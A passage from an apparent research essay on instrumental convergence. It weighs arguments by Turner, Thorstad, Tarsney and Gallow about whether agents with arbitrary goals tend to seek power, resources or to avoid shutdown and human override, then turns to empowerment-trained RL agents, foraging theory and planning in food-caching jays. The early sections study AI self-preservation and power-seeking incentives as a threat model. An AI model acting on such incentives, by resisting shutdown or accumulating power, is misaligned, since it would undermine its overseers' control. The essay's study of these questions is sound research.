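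Like the fork example, this objection relies on the fact that the other goals exist in the theorist's calculation and not in the agent. It is still disputed whether training could easily have produced one of them instead. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this by counting only goals that fit the training data equally well. But a learning algorithm may strongly favour some of those goals over others, and then the figure of *n*/(*n*+1) no longer follows. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify good rewards, so some orderings are more likely than others.

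Another of Thorstad's examples replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the symmetry argument implies that most goals favour entering it. Either this gives engineers an easy remedy for agents that resist shutdown, or a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, and the number of states was a poor guide to its behaviour. The second seems more plausible. If so, the predictions depend on which differences between outcomes matter to the agent, and the hub's three exits are an advantage only if the agent's goal distinguishes between them.

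Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the convergence claim. The agents in this model choose whatever best serves their goals in expectation, and the theorist knows almost nothing about those goals. A position confers more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may work like this, but warns that the claim is heavily idealised, since most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

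When neither position includes the other, it may be impossible to rank them without knowing the goal. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. The table gives the expected result for two agents, each using its option as well as it can.

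| Agent's goal | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the one that is hard to please wants a better chance at the one good outcome. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict which option in each pair an agent with an unknown goal is more likely to choose.

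A general measure of power may therefore not be the most useful thing for an agent with a settled goal to compute. In cases like these, the measure would give no answer or sometimes the wrong one, whereas working out how each option affects the goal always gives the right one. The measure is more useful to an agent that doesn't yet know what it will want, like the student choosing a degree.

Tarsney's prediction is stronger for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Almost any goal gives an agent reason to seek such power, unless its prospects are already very good or it would have to give up too much in the attempt. In a world of many rivals, where even the strongest has no realistic chance of such control, convergence may be of little use in predicting what an agent will do.

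Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, the decision-theoretic critique mentioned earlier, also supports part of the thesis. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises it, random desires guarantee nothing, but they do bias an agent towards preserving its desires and towards "choices which afford more choices later on". This is close to what Turner and colleagues prove about options, but it does not establish their conjecture about resources. Thorstad also reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

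Gallow also warns that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If power just means being able to pursue your ends effectively at no cost, then it is obviously useful. Tarsney answers that even simple results can be informative, because they imply that an agent may accept some cost or risk to reach a more powerful position. *The Veto Variable* avoids Gallow's objections in another way, by deriving an agent's incentive concerning human override without averaging over goals, but it leaves the size of that incentive as an open question.

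### Agents trained to maximise empowerment

Designers can also make a measure of power the agent's objective. The usual measure is empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions can influence its future observations or states:

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(A)}\; I(A;\,S_{+}\mid S_0=s)$$

*I* is mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much you would learn about the later state *S*₊ by finding out which behaviour *A* the agent chose in *s*. The maximum is over all probability distributions over behaviours. If the environment is deterministic, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a set number of steps. That is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, at the hub and log₂ 1, or zero, in the left end state. The calculation uses no reward function, so an agent that maximises empowerment goes right at the fork even if the left end state would be better for some other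 purpose.

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents on an estimate of empowerment in several simulated environments. Their method uses two policies. The first learns skills. It receives a random string of numbers and earns reward when a classifier can identify that string from the policy's starting and current states. The estimate is high for states from which this policy can carry out many distinguishable skills. The second policy receives the estimate as its reward, so it learns to move to those states.

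In one environment, a fast version of the survival game Crafter, the agents gathered wood and saplings, built crafting tables and used them to make tools, all without any reward from the game. They also dodged or killed zombies, and early in training they built shelters at night. They typically unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements in a run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier exploration method that also didn't use the game's rewards. An agent that Ji and colleagues rewarded only for staying alive did not learn the more complex crafting.

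An explicit power objective was therefore sufficient for resource-acquiring behaviour in Crafter, but the researchers had chosen what the agent should have power over. They measured empowerment only over the 12 numbers that describe the inventory. If they had included health and hunger, the agent could have scored well by learning to lower its own health. When only the inventory counts, an agent scores well by being able to produce many different inventories, which it can hardly do without gathering materials.

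They tested this choice with a simulated ant in a closed arena with a ball. When empowerment covered all 42 features of the ant and ball, the ant walked to the middle of the arena, where it had room to move in every direction. When it covered only the ball's position, the ant went to the ball. Whether an agent with this kind of objective approaches a useful object can therefore depend on which features empowerment covers.

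Some of the gathering in Crafter may come from a push to explore. Ji and colleagues began training with a skill reward that encourages exploration, and gradually changed it so that the agents' values would estimate empowerment. When they kept the exploratory reward throughout, the agents still unlocked more than nine achievements, although their values no longer estimated empowerment.

In Crafter, the network that picks the moves gives each action a value that estimates future empowerment, so something that tracks a narrow kind of power does guide the agent's choices. But the network could have arrived at these values by learning that wood and crafting tables are good to have, which would be level 2. The bare-room test described earlier could show whether it did, provided the agent could no longer use or change its inventory.

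No result of that test could show that resource-acquiring behaviour requires a power objective. To show that, agents without such an objective would have to fail to gather resources even when gathering would increase their reward. Agents trained on Crafter's ordinary rewards also gather materials, and the maze agents of Langosco and colleagues collected keys when they were rewarded only for opening chests.

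## What must a forager represent in order to forage well?

Biologists have a mathematical standard for one kind of resource gathering, so we can ask how little an agent can represent and still do it well. Many animals feed in patches, such as berry bushes, that yield less the longer the animal stays. An animal that leaves too soon spends too much time travelling, while one that stays too long gets food too slowly. In his marginal value theorem, published in 1976, the ecologist Eric Charnov showed that a forager should leave when the rate at which it gains food in the patch falls to its average rate across the whole environment, including travel time.

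### The marginal value theorem

Suppose all patches are alike and the trip between them takes τ steps. If a forager gets *g*(*T*) units of food by staying *T* steps, and stays that long in every patch, its average yield per step is

$$R(T)=\frac{g(T)}{T+\tau}$$

This average is highest where its slope is zero. Differentiating and rearranging gives the theorem:

$$g'(T)=\frac{g(T)}{T+\tau}$$

The left side is the patch's yield at the moment of leaving, and the right side is the average yield. Similarly, another school mark raises a student's average if it is higher than that average.

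For example, suppose a fresh patch yields 1 unit of food per step, and the yield after *n* steps is exp(−0.01*n*), so that it drops by about 1 per cent a step. A stay of *T* steps then brings in 100(1 − exp(−0.01*T*)) units, and the condition becomes

$$e^{0.01T}=1+0.01\,(T+\tau)$$

With 58 steps of travel, the best stay is about 91 steps. By then the patch's yield has fallen to 0.40, which is also the average over the whole round. With 100 steps of travel, the average is lower, so the best stay rises to about 115 steps, when the yield is 0.32.

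The theorem also covers patches of different quality. The forager should leave every patch at the same yield. In an environment that averages 0.40, it should stay only about 22 steps in a patch that starts at 0.50 and should skip one that starts at 0.35.

The theorem predicts the general pattern of animals' behaviour better than it predicts exact numbers. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, reports that longer trips led to longer stays practically everywhere researchers had looked. But Stephens and John Krebs found only 11 unambiguous quantitative fits in 125 studies of this model and a related model of prey choice, although most of those studies were not designed to test exact numbers. A more recent review, *C. elegans foraging as a model for understanding the neuronal basis*, nevertheless describes the theorem as a good approximation for a broad range of animals. The link between travel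 time and length of stay is little evidence of what goes on inside the animal, because any model in which foragers maximise their rate of intake predicts it.

### Simple rules that come close

A forager that used the theorem as its leaving rule would have to measure the current yield, keep a long-run average and compare the two. But as Stephens points out, the theorem is an abstract condition on when the forager leaves, and a forager can meet it without measuring either quantity.

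In the worked example, a forager can also leave well before or after the best time and lose little food. With 58 steps of travel, a forager that always stays 70 steps, or always 120, gets only about 2 per cent less food than the maximum. A forager with a timer fixed at 91 steps would lose less than 2 per cent if travel lengthened to 100 steps. The timer holds no information about food, so this forager is at level 0.

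Even leaving at random works to some extent. Adler and Kotar, in *Departure time versus departure rate*, analyse a "blundering" forager that leaves each patch at a constant rate, however long it has been there. In the example with 58 steps of travel, the best such forager has a 1.3 per cent chance of leaving at each step and gets about 80 per cent of the maximum.

The timer does so well because every patch is the same. Suppose half the patches are empty but look just like the others. A forager that spends 91 steps in every patch then averages 0.20 units per step, while one that spends 91 steps in full patches but leaves empty ones after 10 averages 0.28. To do this, the second forager must detect food, which puts it at level 1, and its internal state must track how long it has gone without any.

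Biologists call the time between a forager's last find in a patch and its departure the giving-up time. Chickadees searching groups of pine cones for prey gave up after about the same time in good and poor patches, but sooner in environments where they caught more on average. The theorem predicts roughly this. Something in the birds must have adjusted the giving-up time to their general rate of success, but a running record of recent catches would be enough for that.

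The best simple rule for leaving a patch depends on how the food is distributed. If every patch holds the same number of prey, the forager should count its catches and leave after the last. If the number varies a lot, it does better to use a giving-up time, leaving once it has gone a certain time without a catch. Stephens describes an experiment in which Alan Kamil and colleagues gave blue jays a rich patch that always ran out after a fixed number of prey (three, six or nine, depending on the treatment) and a mediocre one that never ran out. Counting would have been the best rule, but the jays seemed to combine it with a giving-up time, though some had up to two months of practice. Combining the two would help if the number of prey suddenly rose, because a jay that only counted would leave too early and never discover the change.

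Another simple mechanism is an urge to stay that fades with time and rises with each find. Suppose the urge starts at 30 units, falls by 1 at each step and rises by 10 whenever the forager finds food. If the forager leaves when the urge reaches zero, it will stay for 30 steps in an empty patch and 90 steps in one where it quickly finds food six times. It stays longer in richer patches even though its only changing internal quantity is the urge, which is neither the current yield nor the average.

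With the right settings, a mechanism of this type can do as well as the theorem. In *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process* (Davidson and El Hady, 2019), the model animal averages noisy measurements of the food it encounters and leaves once enough evidence has built up. Davidson and El Hady solved the model for the conditions under which the animal's decisions are optimal. An animal that inherits suitable settings does not have to work them out.

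### Foragers with no brain and no leader

Latty and Beekman, in *Slime moulds use heuristics based on within-patch experience*, tested whether finding food prolongs a visit to a patch in two species of slime mould. These giant single-celled organisms have no nervous system and feed by spreading over their food and engulfing it. Each patch was a three-by-three grid of oatmeal discs, of which three to six were rich (6 per cent oatmeal) and the rest poor (1 per cent). The discs sat on plastic so that no chemicals could seep into the jelly underneath and reveal the patch's quality. A camera photographed the slime moulds every hour, and one counted as having left once it had stretched at least 2 centimetres beyond the nearest disc.

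The analysis covered 82 individuals of *Physarum polycephalum* and 83 of *Didymium bahiense*. Each rich disc that a *Physarum* engulfed cut its chance of leaving the patch per unit of time to 41 per cent of its previous value, compared with 52 per cent for *Didymium*. Three rich discs would therefore cut a *Physarum*'s chance of leaving to about 7 per cent of its starting value. Poor discs had a weaker effect. After the researchers accounted for the discs each slime mould had eaten, the overall quality of the patch made little or no difference.

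The mechanism may be very simple. Earlier work had shown that *Physarum* moves more slowly and searches closer by after eating rich food, which would keep it in the patch without any memory of how much it had found. Latty and Beekman couldn't rule out a giving-up time, because a slime mould can touch several discs at once while it searches for more, which makes it hard to say when it last found food. Their experiment shows that an organism without a brain adjusts its stay to what it finds, but they didn't measure how close the stays came to optimal.

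Slime moulds can also do this without practice. *Decision-making without a brain* describes how they chose between a better and a worse option, a task researchers had previously given to animals with brains. Each cell took the test only once, so the paper attributes the strategy's efficiency to evolution, not learning.

The harvester ant *Pogonomyrmex barbatus* regulates its foraging without any ant in charge. Foragers lose water as they search the desert for seeds, and the colony gets water from the fats in those seeds, so it benefits from sending out more ants when seeds are easy to find. But no ant assesses the overall food supply, according to *Interactions with Combined Chemical Cues Inform Harvester Ant Foragers' Decisions*. Each forager searches until it finds a seed and then comes straight back, so ants return at a higher rate when food is plentiful. In the narrow entrance tunnel,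 they touch antennae with ants waiting to go out, and these contacts stimulate the waiting ants to leave.

Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon (2012), in *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information*, tested this in 62 trials with 13 colonies in New Mexico. For three minutes of each 20-minute trial they kept returning foragers from reaching the nest, and fewer ants went out. They then modelled the rate α at which ants leave the nest, using short, equal time slots:

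$$\alpha_n=\max\big(\alpha_{n-1}-q\,D_{n-1}+c\,A_n-d,\ \alpha_{\min}\big)$$

Each of the *A* ants that return with food in a slot raises the rate by *c*, and each of the *D* ants that depart lowers it by *q*, because one fewer ant is then waiting in the tunnel. The rate can also decay by *d* per slot, but it never falls below a small minimum. Prabhakar and colleagues set *q* to 0.05 and *d* to zero, and fitted only *c*. The simulated departures followed the observed returns even more closely than the real departures did.

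The rate at which foragers return carries information about the food supply and controls the colony's behaviour. By the definition given earlier, the colony therefore represents the food supply if we treat it as a single agent, even though none of its ants does. This does not test Charnov's theorem, which is about when to leave a patch. *Regulation of harvester ant foraging as a closed-loop excitable system* notes that these colonies do not divide their workers among fixed food sources of different quality, so the decision is how many ants to send.

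### Foraging agents that learn without a built-in model

An agent trained by reinforcement learning has no inherited rule for when to leave a patch, so it has to find one by trial and error. Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, gave this problem to 12 agents in a simulated three-dimensional world with two patches. An agent received reward only while inside a patch, and the reward shrank by about 1 per cent per step. When the agent entered one patch, the other refilled. The researchers trained each agent with a model-free algorithm for about 120 million steps, varying the distance between the patches from one episode to the next.

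The agents learned to leave patches that still had some reward in them and cross empty ground to a fresh one. They stayed about 10 steps longer for each extra metre between the patches. On average they left 15.8 steps (standard error 2.7) later than the theorem prescribes. Wispinski and colleagues calculated the prescribed time from each agent's own average reward, so an agent that travels inefficiently has a lower average and a later prescribed time. The 15.8 steps are therefore measured from the agents' own prescribed times, not from the 91 in the worked example.

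Discounting explains most of the delay. The theorem gives the stay that maximises the long-run average, in which food counts the same whenever it arrives. These agents maximised discounted reward, which gives less weight to food from a fresh patch because it comes only after a trip. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first food after 58 steps of travel counts for only 56 per cent of its undiscounted value. In the worked example, this would lengthen the best stay from 91 steps to almost 120. With the corridor agent's factor of 0.9, the best stay would be more than 600 steps, because the next patch would hardly count.

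Wispinski and colleagues trained three agents at each of four discount rates, and the more patient agents left patches closer to the time the theorem gives as optimal. When the researchers recalculated the optimum with discounting included, the average difference shrank to 0.9 steps, which is indistinguishable from zero. Opposite errors partly offset each other in that average, since the agents stayed too long when the patches were close together and left too early when they were furthest apart.

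In computerised foraging tasks, people and monkeys also tend to stay in a patch longer than the marginal value theorem predicts. Allowing for discounting or attitudes to risk reduces the discrepancy. But mushroom gatherers have behaved as the theorem predicts without any discounting, and it is unclear why people would discount in laboratory tasks but not when gathering mushrooms.

Each patch in the task faded from white to black in proportion to its remaining yield, so an agent could read the yield from the colour instead of estimating it. If the distance between patches were fixed, "leave when the patch is darker than this grey" would be a good rule and would need only level 1. But the agents left at a different shade when the distance changed, so their input or memory must also have carried information about the trip or the recent rate of reward.

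Wispinski and colleagues looked for this in the layer of the network that carries information from one step to the next. In the agent they describe in detail, the activity of some units climbed during a visit, and it climbed faster on visits that ended early. Neurons in the cingulate cortex of foraging monkeys show the same pattern. When the patches were further apart, the activity had further to climb before the agent left, but the speed of the climb didn't change significantly. In the monkeys, both the distance and the speed of the climb changed.

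This resembles a mechanism in which evidence for leaving builds up to a threshold, though Wispinski and colleagues caution that neither the agents nor the animals necessarily use one. They did not alter the activity to see whether the agent would leave earlier or later, so the activity could be a by-product of the decision to leave.

### Does foraging well require a world model?

Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) argue in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents forage efficiently because they can anticipate. They compared DreamerV2, an algorithm that learns a world model, with two model-free algorithms, R2D2 and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, also used for the maze agents). The agents saw a two-dimensional world as small images. The world had two patches 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart, and rewards again fell by about 1 per cent per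 step. Each algorithm had three training runs of 1.5 million steps.

R2D2 showed no sign of learning, and the researchers left it out of the tests. They tested the best policy from each of the other two algorithms in 25 episodes per layout. By the formula above, the optimal stay ranges from about 24 steps for the closest patches to 40 for the most distant. The DreamerV2 agent came near these values, usually staying slightly too long, and the optimal stay fell within the middle half of its stays in at least three of the four layouts. The PPO agent stayed much too long, and the optimal stay fell outside the middle half of its stays in every layout. It also wandered between patches, and on average it stayed longest in the layout where it should have left soonest.

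DreamerV2 uses its world model mainly in training, where it generates imagined sequences (15 steps long in this experiment) and improves its policy on them. It does not search through possible futures each time it moves. When Fonseca and colleagues turned some of the model's predictions back into images, the patches darkened as the agent used them up. The agent's internal states also differed according to how much food was left. So the model contained information about what staying in a patch would lead to.

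These results show that DreamerV2 did better on this task after 1.5 million steps, but they don't show that good foraging needs a world model. Wispinski and colleagues' model-free agents came close to the discounted optimum on average, though they trained for about 80 times as many steps and in a different environment. DreamerV2 may need fewer real steps because it also trains on imagined experience. Fonseca and colleagues also did not tune any of the algorithms, so R2D2's complete failure could just as easily be due to unsuitable settings as to the lack of a model.

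Discounting probably isn't the main reason PPO stays so long. The paper gives DreamerV2's discount factor (0.995) but not PPO's. The trips are so short, though, that even a factor of 0.99 would add only about three steps to the best stay at the greatest distance. PPO's factor would have to be considerably lower to matter much.

A fairer test would tune each algorithm and train it until it stopped improving. If the model-free agents still stayed too long, the case for a world model would be stronger. If they succeeded, we still wouldn't know whether their networks had learned to predict depletion on their own. A separate argument, about agents that can reach many different goals, does not depend on such comparisons.

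### How much these foragers represent

Slime moulds fit level 1, or level 2 if the change in their movement also varies with how well fed they are. Wispinski and colleagues' agents probably reach level 2, because they learned how much future reward to expect from each action as part of their training. The DreamerV2 agent's world model makes the kind of prediction that defines level 3, but Fonseca and colleagues did not test whether the agent uses that prediction when deciding to leave.

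To test whether the agent looks ahead when it acts or relies on habits formed in training, an experimenter could stop the patches from refilling and let the agent's model learn of the change without training the policy further. An agent that looked ahead would stay until its patch was exhausted, while one that relied on habit would leave when the patch reached the usual shade. None of these foragers needs a general concept of resources or an estimate of its own power to behave as it does.

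Taking food as it is found is also a weaker case of resource-acquiring behaviour than accumulating it. The simulated agents get their reward immediately and keep nothing, so they never have to value an item for what it will make possible later. An animal that stores food works for something it will not eat until later, which might seem to require more foresight. The harvester ants come closer to this because they carry seeds into the nest, but Prabhakar and colleagues' equation has no term for how many seeds are already there.

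## Do animals that store food plan for future need?

Animals can start storing food before they have ever run short of it. Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised red squirrels on liquid food in cages with bare floors, so they had never handled a nut or dug a hole. When he gave them nuts, they ate their fill and carried others to a corner. They scratched at the floor, pushed the nut down with their snouts and made covering movements with their paws, even though there was no soil and the nut remained in full view. According to Preston and Jacobs (2009), in *Mechanisms of cache decision making in fox squirrels*, these squirrels also turned their first nut over in their paws in the typical way, at two and a half months old.

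Young birds develop in a similar order. *Development of cognition in corvids* (2026), a review of research on the crow family, describes how young ravens and California scrub-jays start pushing objects into the ground before they can retrieve anything fully hidden. They start caching (storing food for later use) successfully at about the same time as they gain that ability, or later.

Animals do not need to foresee a shortage to store more food either. In all the species described here, the trigger is something the animal senses at the time. MacDougall-Shackleton and colleagues showed in 2003 that captive black-capped chickadees store more when days are short. Siberian hamsters that have gone without food respond mainly by hoarding more, not by eating more. Day and Bartness (2004) produced a similar effect by injecting the hamsters' brains with agouti-related protein, which hunger-sensitive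 nerve cells release. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023) point out in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* that the sight of food alone briefly quietens hunger-sensitive cells in mice. Unlike hamsters, squirrels don't cache until they have eaten enough, which is why Jacobs and Liman fed theirs first.

An animal with an innate tendency to store food can still have a good memory for where it put it. After each of their squirrels had buried about ten nuts, Jacobs and Liman removed the nuts and smoothed over the holes. Two, four or 12 days later, they buried fresh nuts in that squirrel's sites and in an equal number of sites that other squirrels had chosen. After two days, the squirrels dug up 2.7 nuts from their own sites for every one from another squirrel's, although their own sites outnumbered the others by only 1.3 to 1 in the area they searched. The ratio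 of nuts dug up was 2.3 to 1 after four days and 1.6 to 1 after 12. The squirrels favoured their own sites even when another squirrel's was closer. Smell helps squirrels find nuts, but it can't explain this preference, because the nuts in both kinds of site were equally fresh.

Squirrels also choose what to store. Preston and Jacobs handed nuts to wild fox squirrels on a university campus. When the nuts had no shells, the squirrels cached about 83 per cent of almonds but only 29 per cent of peanuts. In another experiment, they cached 63 per cent of hazelnuts in the shell, which keep longer, and 36 per cent of hazelnuts without shells. They often flicked their heads sideways with a nut in their mouths, about twice as often before caching it as before eating it. Preston and Jacobs think the squirrels may do this to weigh the nut.

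These abilities require a squirrel to detect the properties of nuts and remember places, but not to expect hunger in February.

### The case for planning in jays

To find out whether an animal plans, researchers look for actions that serve a need it doesn't have at the time. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can act this way, and other animals may do things that turn out to be useful later, but only because of instinct, habit or what they want now.

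The best-known evidence against this hypothesis is a 2007 experiment by Raby and colleagues. They tested eight western scrub-jays, which Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) call California scrub-jays in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*. On six consecutive mornings, the researchers put each bird in one of two rooms. In one room it got breakfast, and in the other it had to wait two hours for food. The food was powdered, so the birds couldn't cache it and couldn't learn from the results of caching. On the sixth evening, the birds unexpectedly received whole nuts, which they could cache in either room.

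The birds cached an average of about 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other, according to *Time in mind* (2026), a review of research on how animals and people deal with time. If the birds had no preference, a difference this large would arise in about 2 per cent of such experiments. In a second experiment, each room had offered a different food at breakfast, and the birds preferred to cache in each room the food it had lacked. We would expect both results from a bird that predicts where it will wake up short of food and stores food there for that morning.

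Correia and colleagues, also in 2007, tested whether jays could disregard their current appetite when caching food. They used specific satiety, the loss of appetite for a food just eaten in quantity but not for other foods. A jay fed its fill of food A before caching and food B before recovery would want B when caching but A at recovery. In the first session, the jays cached less of the food they had just eaten. In the second and third sessions, they switched to caching the food they would want later. Cheke and Clayton reported a similar ability in Eurasian jays.

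### Two explanations without planning

The timing of this switch suggests a simpler explanation. By the second session, the jays had already recovered caches once. A jay that finds A when it is hungry for A may remember having cached it there, and finding it may then strengthen the jay's tendency to cache A. Psychologists call this the mnemonic association hypothesis. It requires the bird to remember what it cached and where, but not to think ahead when it caches, because all the learning happens at recovery.

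This explanation doesn't work for Raby and colleagues' experiment, because the birds cached only once and never experienced the result. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested another possibility, which Amodio and colleagues call the compensatory caching hypothesis. A jay may tend to put food where it has found little of that food before. It would then put more in the room without breakfast, even if it didn't expect to return.

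This tendency could have evolved because spreading each kind of food widely protects it from thieves that raid only one kind. Neither hypothesis explains all the experiments by itself, but Amodio and colleagues argue that together they can explain every result published at the time.

A jay could well have both mechanisms, so explaining some experiments with one and the rest with the other is less suspicious than it may seem. One way to judge the combination is to build a system with both and see what it does.

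### A simulated jay that doesn't plan

Brea and colleagues built the Plastic Caching Model. One of them, Clayton, had worked on the original jay experiments. Each simulated jay has three main parts: hunger, a memory of its caches, and adjustable tendencies to cache particular foods in particular places.

The model gives each food its own hunger level, *h*, between 0 and 1. Hunger for a food falls while any of it remains in a simulated stomach and rises again once it has gone. A bird that is full of peanuts can therefore still be hungry for worms.

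The memory records which food the bird cached in which tray, and how long ago. Caching a cricket in a tray connects the tray's look and position to a "cricket" unit in the first of seven layers. For the first few days, this connection moves to the next layer each day. Seeing the tray later activates the cricket unit in whichever layer the connection has reached, so the layer indicates the age of the cache. For each food and layer, the bird learns an estimate of how fresh the food will be. The estimate moves towards 1 when the bird finds the food fresh and towards 0 when the food has spoiled.

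This memory reproduces the result of one of the most demanding experiments with real jays. On three successive days, scrub-jays cached peanuts and crickets in three different trays. On days four and five, they opened the first two trays, each three days after filling it, and found that the crickets had rotted, which contradicted their earlier experience. On day six, they searched the third tray less for crickets than for peanuts, although they had not seen whether its crickets had rotted. In the model, three-day-old crickets activate the same unit whichever tray they are in. If each discovery of rotten crickets halves the estimate of freshness, the estimate falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25 before the bird reaches the third tray.

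The third part controls caching. In slightly simplified form, the bird's preference for caching a given food in a given tray is

$$p = w + v\,h + b$$

Here *w* is the caching weight for that food and tray, *h* is the bird's current hunger for the food, *v* sets how much that hunger matters, and *b* is a fixed bias. The model sets a sum below 0 to 0 and a sum above 1 to 1. The bird considers its available actions in random order and takes the first whose preference exceeds a new random number.

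The weight *w* changes when the bird later looks for the food:

$$\Delta w=\begin{cases}-\alpha_1\,w & \text{if the food has gone}\\ -\alpha_2\,w & \text{if it has spoiled}\\ +\alpha_3\,p_{\text{eat}}\,(1-w) & \text{if it is fresh}\end{cases}$$

The three α values are learning rates, and *p*eat is how much the bird wants to eat that food at that moment. This last term explains Correia and colleagues' result. When the jay recovers its caches, it is full of B and hungry for A, so finding A raises the weight for A much more than finding B raises the weight for B. Next time, the higher weight can lead the jay to cache A even though it has just eaten its fill of it.

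### The robbed trays

An experiment by de Kort and colleagues, also from 2007, illustrates the rule. Jays could cache worms in tray A, while a clear plastic cover blocked tray B. A day later, they could search both trays. The experimenter had secretly moved four birds' worms from A to B and left four control birds' worms in A. After two rounds, the birds could cache in either tray. The birds whose worms had been moved now mostly used B, while the control birds still preferred A.

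Suppose the weights for worms start at 0.6 in both trays, and each search changes the weight for A by a tenth of its distance from 0 or from 1. After five failed searches, a robbed bird's weight for A is

$$0.6\times 0.9^5\approx 0.35$$

After five successful searches, a control bird's weight for A is

$$1-0.4\times 0.9^5\approx 0.76$$

If the weight for B is still 0.6, the robbed bird prefers B and the control bird prefers A. Any worms the robbed bird found in B could only strengthen its preference. (These starting values and rates are only for illustration.)

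The memory matters because an empty hole doesn't show what used to be in it. Seeing tray A reactivates the bird's record of the worms, so the failed search lowers its tendency to cache worms there but doesn't affect its tendency to cache peanuts. The lower tendency lasts into the next caching session. When the bird then chooses a tray, it doesn't predict a theft, and it doesn't need to recall the earlier one.

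To deal with Raby and colleagues' experiment, the model has one more rule. While a bird is very hungry for a food (*h* above 0.99) and near a possible cache site, its weight for caching that food there slowly rises towards 1. Suppose the weight starts at 0.3 and the rise has a time constant of 300 minutes. Three hungry mornings of two hours each then bring it to

$$1-0.7\,e^{-360/300}\approx 0.79$$

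In the other room, the bird eats breakfast and its hunger drops, so the weight there changes much less. When the bird is later given whole nuts, it caches more in the room where it went hungry. This form of compensatory caching requires no expectation about the next morning.

### How well the model fits

Brea and colleagues translated the procedures of 28 published experiments into computer code and collected 1,568 measurements from the original papers. For each experiment, they simulated many groups of birds, each with as many birds as the original experiment. They counted a simulated experiment as a success if its one to three most important statistical tests gave the same result as the original on whether an effect was significant.

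The model succeeded in 48 to 55 per cent of simulations on average at the original sample sizes, and in 85 to 90 per cent with ten times as many birds. The lower rate partly reflects the small number of birds in each experiment. Even if the model described jays perfectly, a random group of four or eight would often fail to show a real effect clearly.

They also tested the model with parts fixed or removed. Fixing the caching weights made it worse only at the 11 experiments on planning. Removing the memory as well made it worse at the 11 memory experiments, and without hunger it also failed on the five about satiety. So the parts do different jobs, and the full model does not succeed merely because it can imitate anything.

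The most important comparison was with the Planning-By-Replay Model, a simulated bird that looks ahead. It has the same hunger and memory but no adjustable caching weights. It keeps a list of past events, including which trays were present, how hungry the bird was and what it found. Before caching, it searches the list for the moments most like the present and replays what happened next. If the replay leads to a robbed tray, the bird becomes less likely to cache there. This model fitted the experiments no better than the Plastic Caching Model.

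However, Brea and colleagues fitted the models' parameters to almost every experiment separately. When they used the same parameters for all 28, the models could not capture how much the results varied between experiments, perhaps because of the season or other factors nobody had recorded. The models had between eight and 45 parameters, and Raby and colleagues' experiment supplied only five of the 1,568 measurements. With so many parameters and so few measurements from that experiment, a good fit shows that the hunger rule could have produced the birds' behaviour, but not that it successfully predicted it.

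### Attempts to test the explanations

Amodio and colleagues designed an experiment in which planning and compensation should lead to opposite results. Eurasian jays visited one of three compartments each morning in a fixed rotation for nine days. In the simpler version, food was available every other day. A few hours after the ninth visit, all three compartments were open and the birds could cache. The table shows the schedule for a bird that received food on the first day.

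| Compartment | Visits | Food on those visits | Next visit, if the pattern continued | Compensation | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Days 1, 4, 7 | Yes, no, yes | Day 10, no food | Cache less | Cache most |
| Second | Days 2, 5, 8 | No, yes, no | Day 11, food | Cache most | Cache least |
| Third | Days 3, 6, 9 | Yes, no, yes | Day 12, no food | Cache less | Cache more, if planning beyond the next day |

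The six birds showed neither pattern. Of the models Amodio and colleagues compared, the one that best explained the birds' behaviour was that they spread their caches evenly, with a probability of 0.72. The best compensation model had a probability of 0.16 and the best planning model 0.002. An earlier version of the test, with two kinds of food and also with six birds, supported neither hypothesis. The birds seemed to cache whichever food they liked, regardless of the compartment. One of them cached nothing in that test, and another cached a single item.

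This result is weaker evidence against the two hypotheses than those probabilities might suggest. Each bird had one test, and each visit lasted only 15 minutes, compared with two hours in Raby and colleagues' experiment. In the Plastic Caching Model, the time constant for the effect of hunger can be between 100 and 500 minutes. A 15-minute visit would therefore move a caching weight by at most 14 per cent of its remaining distance to 1, and perhaps only 3 per cent, even if the bird was hungry enough for the rule to apply. One extra hungry visit would make little difference to where the bird cached. A planner might also have struggled with two overlapping cycles, which wild jays are unlikely to encounter.

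The result for Canada jays is harder to explain. Martin, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *No evidence for future planning in Canada Jays*, used a procedure that had produced evidence of planning in scrub-jays. Their birds did the opposite of the scrub-jays and cached where food was usually available. Brea and colleagues suggest that the sample of six birds may have been too small, but this is a less convincing explanation for a preference in the wrong direction than for a lack of preference, which a small sample could easily explain. The species may differ, or Canada jays may store food in places they have come to associate with food, which would need only a learned value for the place.

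*No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays* (2014) reports that scrub-jays cached about as much in trays they would get back after one hour as in those they would get back after 25 or 49 hours. The birds may have had no preference among these delays, or may not have represented them at all. Scrub-jays also keep caching when recovery brings no reward, so the amount they cache is a poor guide to what they expect.

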